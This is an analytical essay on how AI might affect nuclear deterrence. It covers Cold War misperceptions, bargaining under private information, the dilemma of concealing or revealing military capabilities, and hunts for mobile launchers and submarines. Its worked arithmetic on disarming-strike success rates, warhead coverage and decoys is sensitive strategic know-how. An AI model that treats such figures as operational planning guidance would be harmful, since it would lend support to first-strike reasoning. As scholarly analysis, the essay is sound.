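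Two over-trusting states are in the worst position, since each believes it can disarm the other. Two distrustful states are safer in this respect, though they give up any help AI could offer in recognizing false alarms. Judging a capability accurately does not always favor peace. If Arden's system really could disarm Belmar, Arden would be less likely to strike while it underestimated the system.

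### The missile gap

The best-known Cold War case of overrating a rival began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence projected hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States already had.

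The mistake had the results predicted in the table for a state that overrates its rival's ability to disarm it. The US Air Force put a third of its bombers on alert, ready to take off within fifteen minutes, and Kennedy sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes soon after taking office. No war followed, but the new American missiles soon put the Soviet Union at a real disadvantage. Many historians think this was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

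The correction removed one reason for fear, but it was also dangerous, because a first strike looked more practical once officials knew how few missiles the Soviet Union had. During the Berlin crisis of September 1961, Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, outlined a surprise attack by a small force of bombers on Soviet long-range nuclear forces. He thought it might well work, but also that millions of Americans could die if some Soviet weapons survived. Kennedy did not adopt the plan.

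### VRYAN and the 1983 war scare

In the mid-1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed a computer model called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The model was meant to track the "correlation of forces", a Soviet term for the overall balance of power between the two sides. The most detailed American account is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review that the government partly declassified in 2015.

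According to the Board, about 200 KGB employees supplied the model with data. It combined tens of thousands of weighted economic, military and political factors, which Soviet specialists had reportedly chosen because they considered them decisive in the Second World War. The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 percent and preferred 70. By 1984 it had dropped to 45 percent. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. By one account, the Soviet Union would then launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks.

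The Board could not establish how much influence VRYAN had. Its results reportedly went to the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, once a month, but the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on them. It suspected that the top leaders took the numbers seriously because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

Soviet analysts used VRYAN's estimates of military capability to predict American intentions. They assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority, so they treated a falling score as a sign that the danger of war was growing. The estimate may have been roughly right. American simulations designed to approximate VRYAN suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed to meet their wartime objectives. But that is still about 1,500 warheads,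 far more than deterrence by punishment requires. The analysts could therefore have been right that Soviet forces were inferior but wrong that this made an American attack more likely.

Soviet forces became able to launch more quickly in these years. Before 1980, missile submarines on duty had to be able to launch within four hours of an order. By October 1980 they could launch within three hours, and sometime between 1982 and 1985 within 20 minutes. The Board did not trace this change to VRYAN, but a state that feared losing its ability to retaliate would behave this way.

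The fear peaked in 1983. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. In November NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. According to the Board, the Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The American officers in charge of the exercise chose not to respond. The Board praised this decision but attributed it to instinct, because nobody had told the officers that Soviet leaders might be afraid.

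Historians disagree about how close this came to war. *Standing on the Brink*, The Nation's review of Taylor Downing's book on the crisis, puts the danger higher than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. The Board concluded that important Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American first strike, and a later CIA study (1997) also judged the fears closer to genuine than to propaganda. Just after Able Archer, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, warned that NATO's exercises were becoming "increasingly difficult to distinguish from a real deployment" (National Security Archive, 2018).

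Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, uses the archives of former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that there was no near miss. On this account, Soviet leaders never thought the Able Archer exercise concealed an attack and never considered striking first, and the KGB's warning programme was nowhere near operational in November 1983. Miles also quotes Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader during the exercise. In 1981, as head of the KGB, Andropov told the head of East German intelligence that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He thought it wanted enough superiority to checkmate the Soviet Union without fighting.

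Miles and the Board may disagree partly because they describe different things. Miles describes a programme to detect preparations for an attack, while the Board described a model of the long-term balance of power, which it believed had been running since the 1970s. A government can fear a rival's growing superiority without expecting an imminent attack. Andropov's remark fits that kind of fear, and it is fairly good evidence because he made it privately to an ally, though he did so two years before the exercise. The alert in East Germany and Poland shows that Soviet commanders took precautions, but not that they expected an attack. The Soviet fear of American superiority was probably real, but there is little direct support for the claim that Soviet leaders nearly launched a nuclear attack in November 1983.

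American intelligence agencies also made a mistake in 1984, when they told the president with great confidence that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of war. The Board thought the agencies should have set out several explanations, estimated the probability of each, and considered the consequences of wrongly rejecting it. Even an analyst who thought Soviet expressions of fear were probably propaganda would then have advised caution, because provoking a frightened nuclear power could be catastrophic.

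### Does uncertainty deter?

Kennedy's decision in 1961 supports a reassuring view of misperception. On this view, nobody can know before a nuclear war whether a disarming strike would work, and no sensible leader would risk the country's survival on an untested system. Jervis wrote that no leader had ever accepted uncertainties as great as those of a first strike. If this view is right, better AI may change very little, because doubt will still deter leaders from striking first.

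The arithmetic supports this view when Arden is thinking only of what it could gain. In the earlier example of the province, a 1 percent chance of full retaliation was enough to cancel out the expected gain, and no test could show that a targeting system would work 99 percent of the time against an enemy trying to defeat it.

Doubt about whether its disarming system will work restrains Arden much less if it expects to be attacked, because waiting no longer looks safe. In the earlier threshold table, a one-in-ten chance that the system fails would raise Arden's threshold only from 0.33 to 0.43. Leaders sometimes gamble when waiting looks worse. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 because its leaders thought their position would otherwise deteriorate, even though its army put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty and its navy expected to lose half its ships. The comparison is imperfect because Japan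 did not face nuclear retaliation.

Jervis gives a psychological reason for such gambles. Most people would rather take a 20 percent chance of losing $55 than lose $10 for certain, even though the gamble costs slightly more on average. A leader who thinks war is almost certain may likewise choose a first strike that offers a small chance of escaping unharmed. Jervis adds that crises this severe are extremely rare. Even in the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy put the chance of war at no more than 50 percent, and he seems to have meant any armed conflict.

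The argument also assumes that leaders recognise how uncertain they are. In experiments that Jervis cites, people gave ranges that they were 90 percent sure contained the right answer, but only 75 percent of the ranges did. If Arden's leaders overestimate their knowledge in the same way, a real 25 percent chance of failure will feel to them like 10 percent. Uncertainty does not deter a leader who has no doubts. AI could make overconfidence worse if it replaces disagreement among analysts with a single high-confidence estimate.

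Uncertainty affects the defender too. If neither side knows whether Arden can find Belmar's launchers, Arden has a reason to hold back, but Belmar has a reason to go on alert. Uncertainty is most stabilising when the attacker is less certain than the defender.

*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of Edward Geist's book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), explains why Geist doubts that AI will "lift the fog of war". Sensors can be faulty and enemies can plant false information. Analysts need a theory to decide which data to ignore, and the data alone can't provide one. The computing needed to combine data into a single picture can also grow much faster than the amount of data, so a calculation that locates every launcher may finish too late to be useful, after the launchers have moved.

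The argument about computing is the weaker of the two. As Lin points out, it applies to the worst possible case, and an approximate answer may take far less computation. Arden needs only a good enough picture of the battlefield. But an approximate answer depends on assumptions about the problem, and Belmar will try to make those assumptions false.

Geist's stronger point is that the defender can use AI too. Belmar knows its own launchers better than Arden does, and it can test decoys against simulated attacks until it finds ones that work. Arden has to plan its strike without knowing which decoys Belmar has chosen. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist thinks AI could in this way become a "fog of war machine" that lets nuclear deterrence hold.

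But deception can protect Belmar's launchers without deterring Arden. The decoys worked when Arden's system counted 57 launchers, most of them inflatable, but they also made Arden's leaders overconfident and so more willing to attack. For deception to deter, Arden must suspect that it is being fooled, so Belmar has to let Arden know that it uses good decoys without revealing enough for Arden to recognise them.

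## Why states conceal AI capabilities and rivals cannot measure them

Belmar could correct many of Arden's mistakes by telling it how many launchers it has, where they hide and which ones are inflatable decoys. Belmar won't, because the same facts would help Arden destroy the launchers. So some false beliefs about military strength last even when nobody is careless or biased, because the state that knows the truth has good reasons to hide it or lie about it.

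### Private information and the incentive to lie

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight. War is costly, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose Arden has a 60 percent chance of winning a conventional war for the disputed province, and the war would cost each side 10 percent of the province's value. Fighting is then worth 50 percent of the province to Arden (60 − 10) and 30 percent to Belmar (40 − 10). Any division that gives Arden between 50 and 70 percent is better for both than war.

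Now suppose Arden secretly acquires AI targeting that raises its chance of winning to 80 percent, while Belmar thinks the chance is 50 percent. Arden will accept no less than 70 percent of the province, and Belmar will offer no more than 60. They fight, although both would have been better off if Belmar had known the truth and offered 75.

If Arden told Belmar about the system, Belmar couldn't tell whether the claim was true, because an Arden without the system would say the same thing to get a better deal. As Game Theory 101's *How does incomplete information cause war?* explains, weak states always have a reason to bluff, so talk alone conveys nothing. Fearon concluded that fully rational states can end up at war only because they have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, or because they can't trust each other to keep an agreement. Better analysis might reduce the many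 misjudgements that Jervis traced to the way leaders think, but the incentive to misrepresent private information would remain even if every analyst reasoned perfectly.

Nuclear weapons normally make this problem much less dangerous, because almost any division of the province is better than a nuclear war, even if the two governments disagree completely about who would win. The problem returns if Arden privately believes it can disarm Belmar, because the two then disagree about how destructive the war would be.

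### The conceal-or-reveal dilemma

Arden could settle the matter by proving that its system works, but doing so may ruin the system. A clandestine capability is a military capability that loses much of its value once a rival learns of it. For example, a cyber attack may stop working as soon as the enemy repairs the flaw it exploits, whereas a new tank still works after the enemy has seen it.

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) compares a hidden capability to the device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. The device will destroy all life if anyone attacks the Soviet Union, but the Soviets have not yet announced it. A secret weapon deters nobody. If its owner announces it without evidence, the rival will probably suspect a trick, as an American general does in the film. If the owner demonstrates it, the rival may believe in it but then develop a countermeasure.

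Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that whether a state conceals or reveals a capability depends on whether it has other ways of doing the same job and on how well the rival can respond. Most earlier scholars had concluded that states would nearly always choose secrecy. The table applies Green and Long's conditions to two cases from the 1980s.

| | Rival can counter it easily | Rival would struggle to counter it |
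|---|---|---|
| State has no substitute | Conceal (Canopy Wing) | Depends on the case |
| State has substitutes | Depends on the case | Reveal (Soviet radio intercepts) |

According to East German intelligence sources, Canopy Wing was an American programme to jam Soviet military command. The Soviets could fairly easily have fixed the weaknesses it exploited, so the United States had good reason to keep it secret. The United States did publish intercepts of Soviet air-defence radio after the shooting down of the Korean airliner in 1983. Green and Long suggest that it could risk this because it had other sources and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

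A state may conceal a capability at first and reveal it later. *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (Long, International Security, 2021) describes how the United States did this with its ability to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s, it expected the submarines' movements to give early warning of a major war. It kept the capability secret because it had few other sources of warning and thought the Soviets could respond by making their submarines quieter. John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, revealed it to the Soviets anyway. They built missiles with longer ranges and moved their submarines closer to home, where they could protect them. By the 1980s, the United States had recovered some of its tracking ability, and its admirals discussed it openly in Congress. They wanted to persuade the Soviets that competing under water was hopeless, and believed Soviet shipyards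 would struggle to build quiet submarines even if they knew what was wrong.

Long judges this disclosure fairly effective. But according to Cote's history of the submarine contest, truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines appeared in the mid-1980s, so the Americans may have been overconfident about how long their advantage would last. The Walker affair also exposed a risk of secrecy. The United States took some time to work out what had happened, and until then it could have relied on an advantage that the Soviet Union was already removing.

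Allison and Herzog (2020), in *Correspondence*, responded to Green and Long by raising the risk of technological diffusion, since a state that reveals a capability may teach other states to build it. This matters even if the capability has substitutes and the rival can't counter it, because the rival might copy it. The risk seems particularly serious for AI. After a demonstration, every other government knows that a method can work, and a stolen copy of the software may be usable at once, while a stolen missile design still requires a factory. A state might reduce this risk by showing what a system does without showing how it works.

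In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft technology worked while feeding them false details about how, according to Green and Long. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a working Soviet countermeasure. *Selective Disclosure*, a 2020 report by the Washington think tank CSBA, describes how states can also use partial disclosure to provoke a rival into wasting money on defences against something it only half understands. The report notes that China and Russia already choose what to disclose.

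If Green and Long are right, public information about military AI is a misleading sample. The Pentagon can safely tell Congress how many people use Maven, because a rival can't do much with the number. It has far less reason to disclose an algorithm that recognises mobile launchers by their crews' habits, since the crews could change them. Rivals therefore probably hear least about the capabilities that matter most to a first strike.

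### Revealing a secret during a crisis

Long doubts that revealing a capability during a crisis achieves much, because the rival may back down, fix the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. In a long peacetime competition, a state has a better chance of turning a disclosure into lasting political gains.

In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a December 2024 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu see more use for crisis disclosures. Their formal model has an aggressor and a defender who treat their rivalry as zero-sum and are unsure of each other's strength. The model identifies circumstances in which disclosure is rational, but it is not an experiment and does not measure how often disclosure would work.

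When one side is much stronger and the weaker side has not recognised this, the stronger side can reveal a weapon instead of making a more direct military threat. When the two sides are about equal, a defender can reveal a weapon to make a rival that is taking large risks more cautious, though this requires good intelligence about the rival's leaders. A state can also use a new weapon to repair its reputation after its forces have performed badly elsewhere. Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to do this because of its losses in Ukraine.

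Jensen and colleagues disagree with Long partly about what counts as success. In their CSIS model, a disclosure can be worthwhile if it buys time for negotiation, even if the rival later finds a countermeasure. But the argument for disclosure is much weaker when the system can find nuclear launchers. If Arden reveals such a system during a crisis, Belmar learns, just when it most fears attack, that it might be disarmed. It might give up the province, or it might set its missiles to launch on warning. Jensen and colleagues themselves warn that pressure to reveal new weapons could trigger escalation.

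### Why AI is harder to assess than missiles

In 1961 satellite photographs settled the dispute over the missile gap because missiles and their launch sites were large, distinctive and slow to build. Photographs could not settle a similar dispute about AI, because they can show a data centre but not whether its computers are tracking launchers or forecasting the weather. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is hard to count and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. *Dual Use Deception* (2023) describes a similar difficulty in telling civilian from military uses in space, where a harmless net for clearing debris looks much like a weapon.

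Software also changes faster than hardware. A new missile needs flight tests, which other countries can watch on radar, but an update to a targeting system might reach every headquarters overnight without any visible sign. If Belmar steals a copy of Arden's software in January, it may know little about the version Arden uses in June.

Even a system's owner can't reliably predict from test results how it will perform in war. A test can include only the tricks its designers thought of, and Belmar will look for others, as it did with its inflatable decoys. Arden could run more realistic tests, but its testers would still have to guess what Belmar's best engineers would try.

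The same algorithm can also be far more useful to one army than to another. To find a mobile launcher, Arden needs recent images of that type of launcher, satellites that pass overhead often enough, and officers who can get a weapon to the right place before the launcher moves. Belmar would have to learn about all three to judge the system. Conventional weapons pose a milder version of this problem. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, observes that modern warships are "black boxes" in peacetime. China's newer destroyers resemble American ones, but outsiders can't tell whether their electronics are as good.

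Fearon's argument assumes that each state at least knows its own strength, which may be false when the AI is secret. Holmes notes that forces which never practise with a hidden weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly or find that it doesn't work. According to Green and Long, the Pentagon restricts knowledge of its most secret programmes so tightly that few officials know about all of them. Even in classified wargames, many players are told only that a secret capability exists and will work, and one American wargamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust". A president could therefore make a false claim about a secret targeting system while believing it to be true.

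### What slow adoption and commercial AI reveal

A November 2026 Perry World House paper on AI and nuclear risk is less pessimistic. It argues that the speed of AI progress matters less than the speed at which militaries can absorb it, which is slow. A military has to fit new technology into its training, doctrine and routines before it gains much advantage. And because companies develop much of the technology, its standards and testing practices are already partly public. The paper uses these points to argue that governments can make useful agreements about AI, but the same points also suggest that rivals can learn something about each other's capabilities.

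This argument is convincing for command systems. Maven took years to spread through the American military, leaving a trail of budgets, contracts, exercises and testimony. Belmar could follow a similar trail in Arden and would be unlikely to miss a complete change in how Arden's army plans operations. It could also buy access to the commercial language models that Arden's staff officers use and test them.

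The argument is weaker for finding nuclear forces. A small unit of analysts with access to existing satellites might be able to use a new launcher-tracking algorithm even if the rest of the army is not retrained. If the algorithm was trained on secret images, Belmar would learn little about it from public tests of commercial models. Slow absorption also protects a rival less once the platform is in place, because the platform's users can receive a better algorithm without learning a new job.

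### An experiment on not knowing

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports two wargames from 2023 that tested how officials might react to not knowing a rival's AI capabilities. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, made decisions for Green State in a crisis with Purple State, a nuclear rival that was threatening Green's ally. The researchers had scripted Purple to escalate whatever the players did. They randomly assigned the players to two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group learned how Purple's AI compared with Green's.

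In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24, which the researchers had graded from 1 (mildest) to 6. Level 3 responses made up 36 percent of choices among players who knew about Purple's AI and 60 percent among players who did not. Players who knew about the AI chose the mildest level ten times, while the others chose it four times. CSIS interpreted the level 3 choices as attempts to probe an unfamiliar rival, but the average level of escalation was about the same in both groups.

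The two groups differed more clearly in the third round, after Purple had attacked Green's early-warning radars, intelligence satellites and bomber bases with conventional weapons. The players who did not know about Purple's AI chose significantly harsher conventional retaliation, partly to make up for what they did not know. The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation.

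The experiment gives limited support to the idea that ignorance of a rival's AI can make a conventional war more violent. There were few players, and those in the same group discussed the crisis together, so their choices were not independent. The informed group also knew that the two sides' AI was about equal. Its restraint might have come from this reassurance, and players who learned that Purple was far ahead might have reacted differently. Both states also had a second-strike capability throughout, so we can infer little from the similar ratings of nuclear risk about a crisis in which one side fears that AI could disarm it.

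*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that must trade safety against speed in a race to deploy a dangerous military technology. In this model, learning about a rival can reduce the risk if the rival turns out to be far ahead or far behind, but can increase it if the race turns out to be close.

### Whether Arden should demonstrate its tracking system

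Suppose Arden has a new AI system that can find 54 of Belmar's 60 mobile launchers. The system has detected that fuel trucks visit each hiding place on a fixed schedule. Belmar doesn't know this, but it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Arden has some kind of working system. The two countries are arguing about a province again, and Arden's leaders are considering what to reveal.

If Arden says nothing, Belmar's inference depends on whether it thinks Arden would reveal a working system. Suppose Belmar starts with a 30 percent estimate that Arden has one. If Belmar thinks Arden would reveal it half the time, then in 100 possible cases Arden stays silent in 85 and has the system in 15 of those, so silence lowers the estimate to about 18 percent. If Belmar thinks Arden would always hide the system, silence is no evidence and the estimate stays at 30 percent. The second belief is more reasonable,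 since Arden has no substitute for the system and Belmar could counter it cheaply.

Arden could claim to have a system it lacks or deny having one it has, so neither statement should much change Belmar's estimate of the probability that Arden has one. Even if Arden has no system and wants to reassure Belmar, it can't prove that it isn't hiding one. If Belmar's generals insist on launch on warning whenever the estimate is above 25 percent, Arden's reputation for secrecy is enough to put Belmar's missiles on a hair trigger.

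Arden demonstrates the system by sending Belmar's government the positions of ten launchers on three consecutive days. Suppose an Arden without the system would have a one in ten chance of getting the same list from a spy, and would be just as willing to send it. Then 30 possible Ardens with the system and 7 of the 70 without it could have sent the list, so Belmar's estimate of the chance that Arden has the system rises to 30 out of 37, or 81 percent.

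Belmar might now concede the province. It will certainly want to know how Arden found the launchers, and meanwhile it has a strong reason to go on alert. Suppose Belmar takes three months to discover that its fuel schedule reveals the launchers, then changes the schedule so that Arden's system finds only 18 instead of 54. During those three months, Arden knows its advantage will soon disappear, which gives it a reason to attack soon if it expects a war eventually. Belmar can work this out too, so it has even more reason to fear an attack.

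**Arden demonstrates the system but lies about how it works.** It hints that it located the launchers from their radio signals. Belmar orders its crews to stop transmitting and concludes that they are safe again. But the fuel trucks keep to their schedule, so Arden's system still works, and Arden knows that it can find 54 launchers. The demonstration no longer deters Belmar, which may refuse to compromise because it thinks it has solved the problem.

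If Arden wants to prevent a war rather than win the province, it would do better to demonstrate the software that helps its own launchers hide. It could, for example, invite Belmar to watch an exercise in which the launchers disperse, without showing where they go. This would make Belmar less confident that its own first strike would succeed, without making it more afraid that Arden would strike first.

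## Whether AI can find and destroy a rival's retaliatory forces

If a system found 54 of Belmar's 60 mobile launchers, that would be a major intelligence success, but the six it missed could still destroy six cities. To disarm Belmar, Arden has to find nearly every weapon and destroy them all at nearly the same time.

### The steps of a disarming strike

For each weapon, Arden must complete five steps:

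1. Detect it, by picking up an image, sound or radio signal that might come from a launcher or submarine.
2. Identify it as a real weapon and not a fuel truck, a decoy or a whale.
3. Track it until the attack begins.
4. Pass its position to a missile, aircraft or submarine within reach.
5. Strike before it has moved too far for the weapon to destroy it.

Arden must do this for every target at once, because any crew that survives the first explosions will know the war has begun. Attacking Belmar's command system at the same time might delay the order to retaliate, but Belmar would still have its surviving weapons.

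An attacker can skip most of these steps against missile silos, which can't move and can be photographed from space. Silos used to be protected by their concrete. Lieber and Press (2017), in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, calculate that in 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo, and that better guidance has since raised the chance to about 90 percent. If Arden aimed two such warheads at each of 200 silos, and every miss were independent, about two silos would survive. AI contributed little to this change. Silos are now useful for retaliation mainly to a state that fires before the attack lands, so a state that wants to wait has to rely on weapons that are hard to find.

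### Why 98 percent may not be enough

Suppose Belmar has 50 mobile launchers with one warhead each, and Arden has a 98 percent chance of destroying any one of them, independently of the others. The chance that Arden destroys all 50 is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that none survives | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 5 |
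| 0.98 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 0.05 |

Even 98 percent is hard to reach, because all five steps have to work. Each would have to succeed 99.6 percent of the time.

In the earlier example, the province was worth 10 units to Arden, and each city destroyed was a loss of 50 units. At a 98 percent success rate, Arden's expected loss from retaliation is 50 units, five times the value of the province. At 99.9 percent, the expected loss is only 2.5 units, and the attack looks worthwhile. Arden's decision could therefore depend on whether its failure rate is one in 50 or one in 1,000. To be 95 percent confident of the lower rate, it would need about 3,000 successful trials in a row against real launchers hidden by Belmar's crews.

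The table also assumes that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others. But Arden would use the same classifier, training images and communications network for all 50. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Belmar has a decoy that fools the classifier and saves ten launchers. Apart from the decoy, Arden's system destroys 99.9 percent of its targets. The average success rate is again about 98 percent, which leaves about one surviving launcher on average. But Arden now has an 86 percent chance of a perfect strike and a 10 percent chance of leaving at least ten launchers. If failures were independent, the chance of ten or more survivors would be less than one in a million.

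Assigning a second warhead to each launcher cuts a 2 percent failure rate to 0.04 percent if failures are independent. It doesn't help if the classifier has mistaken a decoy for a launcher, because both warheads hit the decoy. Tests without that decoy would not have revealed the flaw.

### Finding mobile launchers

Crews hide mobile launchers under netting or bridges, or in tunnels, and move them in short bursts at night or under cloud. AI helps most with detecting and identifying them. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, called this a classic pattern-recognition problem in a large dataset. The United States probably collects far more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them for use as training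 data.

Satellites alone probably won't be enough to find mobile missiles. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, Bracken (2020) expects progress to come from combining many sources, such as drone video, phone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and reports from insiders. AI would decide where to point the sensors and would assemble the results.

The United States was already hunting Soviet mobile missiles in the 1980s, before modern AI. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes how launchers travelled in convoys with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, and how the convoys' radio messages could give them away. When a convoy reported reaching "Location XYZ", analysts could not at first tell where it was, but once they had matched the name to a place, later reports using that name would reveal the convoy's position. Washington wanted to be able to destroy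 at least 50 to 75 percent of the Soviet mobile force. Most of the results are still secret, though Long and Green found signs of substantial success. Destroying 75 percent of Belmar's 50 launchers would still leave it with about a dozen.

Tracking and striking are harder to speed up. Horowitz points out that a launcher can move while the attacker relays its position to the weapons and while those weapons are in flight. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour, and one of Arden's warheads destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres. If analysts take 20 minutes to confirm a sighting and the missile takes 10 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of the sighting. Arden would need at least 45 warheads to cover that area. If AI cut the analysis to seconds, the launcher could travel less than 7 kilometres, and Arden would need at least five warheads.

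Because the area grows with the square of the delay, faster analysis greatly reduces the number of warheads needed. But software can't shorten the missile's flight, so Arden would still need at least 250 warheads for 50 launchers. It might need fewer if the launchers were too heavy to leave the roads.

Belmar can also make the search harder cheaply by covering stretches of road with netting, building decoys and driving faster. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, studied a proposed American system of radar satellites and doubted that it could follow Chinese launchers continuously if their crews took fairly simple countermeasures. Li also found that the launchers' survival was not guaranteed, so neither country could be fully confident. Long and Green object that Li left out intercepted signals, stealthy drones and sensors hidden on the ground.

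Past wars provide some evidence, though none included an attack on a nuclear missile force. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers with no confirmed kills. Long and Green think this case is misleading because the United States had not mapped the launch sites beforehand, Iraqi crews communicated by landline and courier, and the attackers used conventional bombs, which require a much more exact target location than nuclear warheads do.

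Israel prepared for years before it attacked Iran in June 2025. According to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, Israel claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves and only tens in the waves that followed. This was a major success for a conventional campaign, but a nuclear state that kept two-thirds of its launchers would have no trouble retaliating. The much larger AI-assisted campaign of 2026 also failed to stop Iran from striking American forces. So far, AI has made hunting launchers more productive, but the share destroyed has not come near 98 percent.

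### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are harder to find than land-based launchers. They can stay submerged for months in a vast ocean, and seawater blocks radar and most light. Hunters therefore rely mainly on sound, but modern submarines are very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without either having detected the other.

The United States has overcome the difficulty of finding submarines before. As Long and Green explain, sound can travel for hundreds of miles in a deep layer of the ocean, where differences in temperature and pressure keep bending it back towards the middle of the layer. The US Navy used this effect by laying microphones on the seabed, which gave the rough position of Soviet submarines passing between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. A quiet American submarine could then follow one, sometimes for its whole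 patrol. Lieber and Press say that in some periods the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Trailing them became much harder once the Soviets kept them in shallower waters near home.

*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) shows why better algorithms may not restore that advantage. A sonar system must classify faint sounds as submarines or noise thousands or millions of times an hour. A system that makes a million of these classifications an hour and mistakes noise for a submarine once in 100,000 times would raise 240 false alarms a day while looking for perhaps ten submarines. Making it less sensitive reduces the false alarms but causes it to miss quiet submarines. AI can improve this trade-off, but Stefanick expects the gains from signal processing to be smaller than the losses from quieter submarines and noisier seas.

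The submarine's movement adds further uncertainty. If a searcher with a perfect sensor can sweep an area once in time *T*, it is certain to find a stationary target. A moving submarine may slip into water that the searcher has already covered. In the standard formula for a random search, the chance of finding it after time *t* is

*1 − e^(−t/T)*

This gives a 63 percent chance of finding a given submarine after one full sweep's worth of searching and a 95 percent chance after three. Even at 95 percent for each submarine, Arden has only a 60 percent chance of finding all ten. It would then have to track them all until the attack. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be worse than missing all 50 launchers.

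*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes finding submarines without relying on sound. Large groups of satellites would use radar to spot submarines' wakes and lasers to find submarines within about 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow them. Radar can detect wakes in some conditions, but Stefanick found no evidence that it works reliably in the open ocean against a submarine moving slowly at great depth. Horowitz notes that the drones have small batteries and can't easily communicate underwater. AI could steer them better, but watching even part of an ocean would take a very large number of them.

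The same drones and sensors can protect submarines. Russia and China keep theirs mostly in waters near home, known as bastions, where ships, aircraft and mines can threaten American hunters. Sensors are also much easier to install and maintain there than off a rival's coast. Stefanick therefore expects new technology to help the protectors more than the hunters, and missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019) contains the objection that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical reason to think American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. The exchange also includes Lieber and Press's side of the dispute.

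Gottemoeller, a former American arms negotiator, is more pessimistic. In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), she suggests that both mobile missiles and submarines could lose their concealment in 20 to 25 years, partly because quantum sensors may pick up much fainter signals. Her forecast differs from Stefanick's less than it seems to, because it mostly concerns the period after the next two decades.

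### Whether research can outrun countermeasures

Most writers on both sides agree that a disarming strike against a major nuclear power is extremely hard today and that the defender will respond to any new threat. They disagree mainly about speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani compare how long AI progress takes to produce a military advantage with how long a threatened state takes to adapt. They expect states to adapt fast enough, because many countermeasures are simple and survival is at stake, but they admit that very rapid AI progress could create a dangerous period before the defender catches up.

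Pimpale thinks a country could plausibly have a window in which it can find and destroy a rival's retaliatory forces. On this view, these forces have been safe mostly because finding and destroying them is expensive, not because physics rules it out. AI that did most of the engineering could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, but only for the leading country. That country could then build satellites, drones and interceptors faster than its rival could afford new launchers.

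The evidence for a tenfold cut in costs is incomplete. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, which devote 28 to 48 percent of their spending to research and development and about 21 percent to administration. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, it would also have to cut manufacturing and launch costs by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Some of this is possible, because components can cost far more than their materials. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Much of the difference pays for design and testing, though, and engineers still have to test hardware physically.

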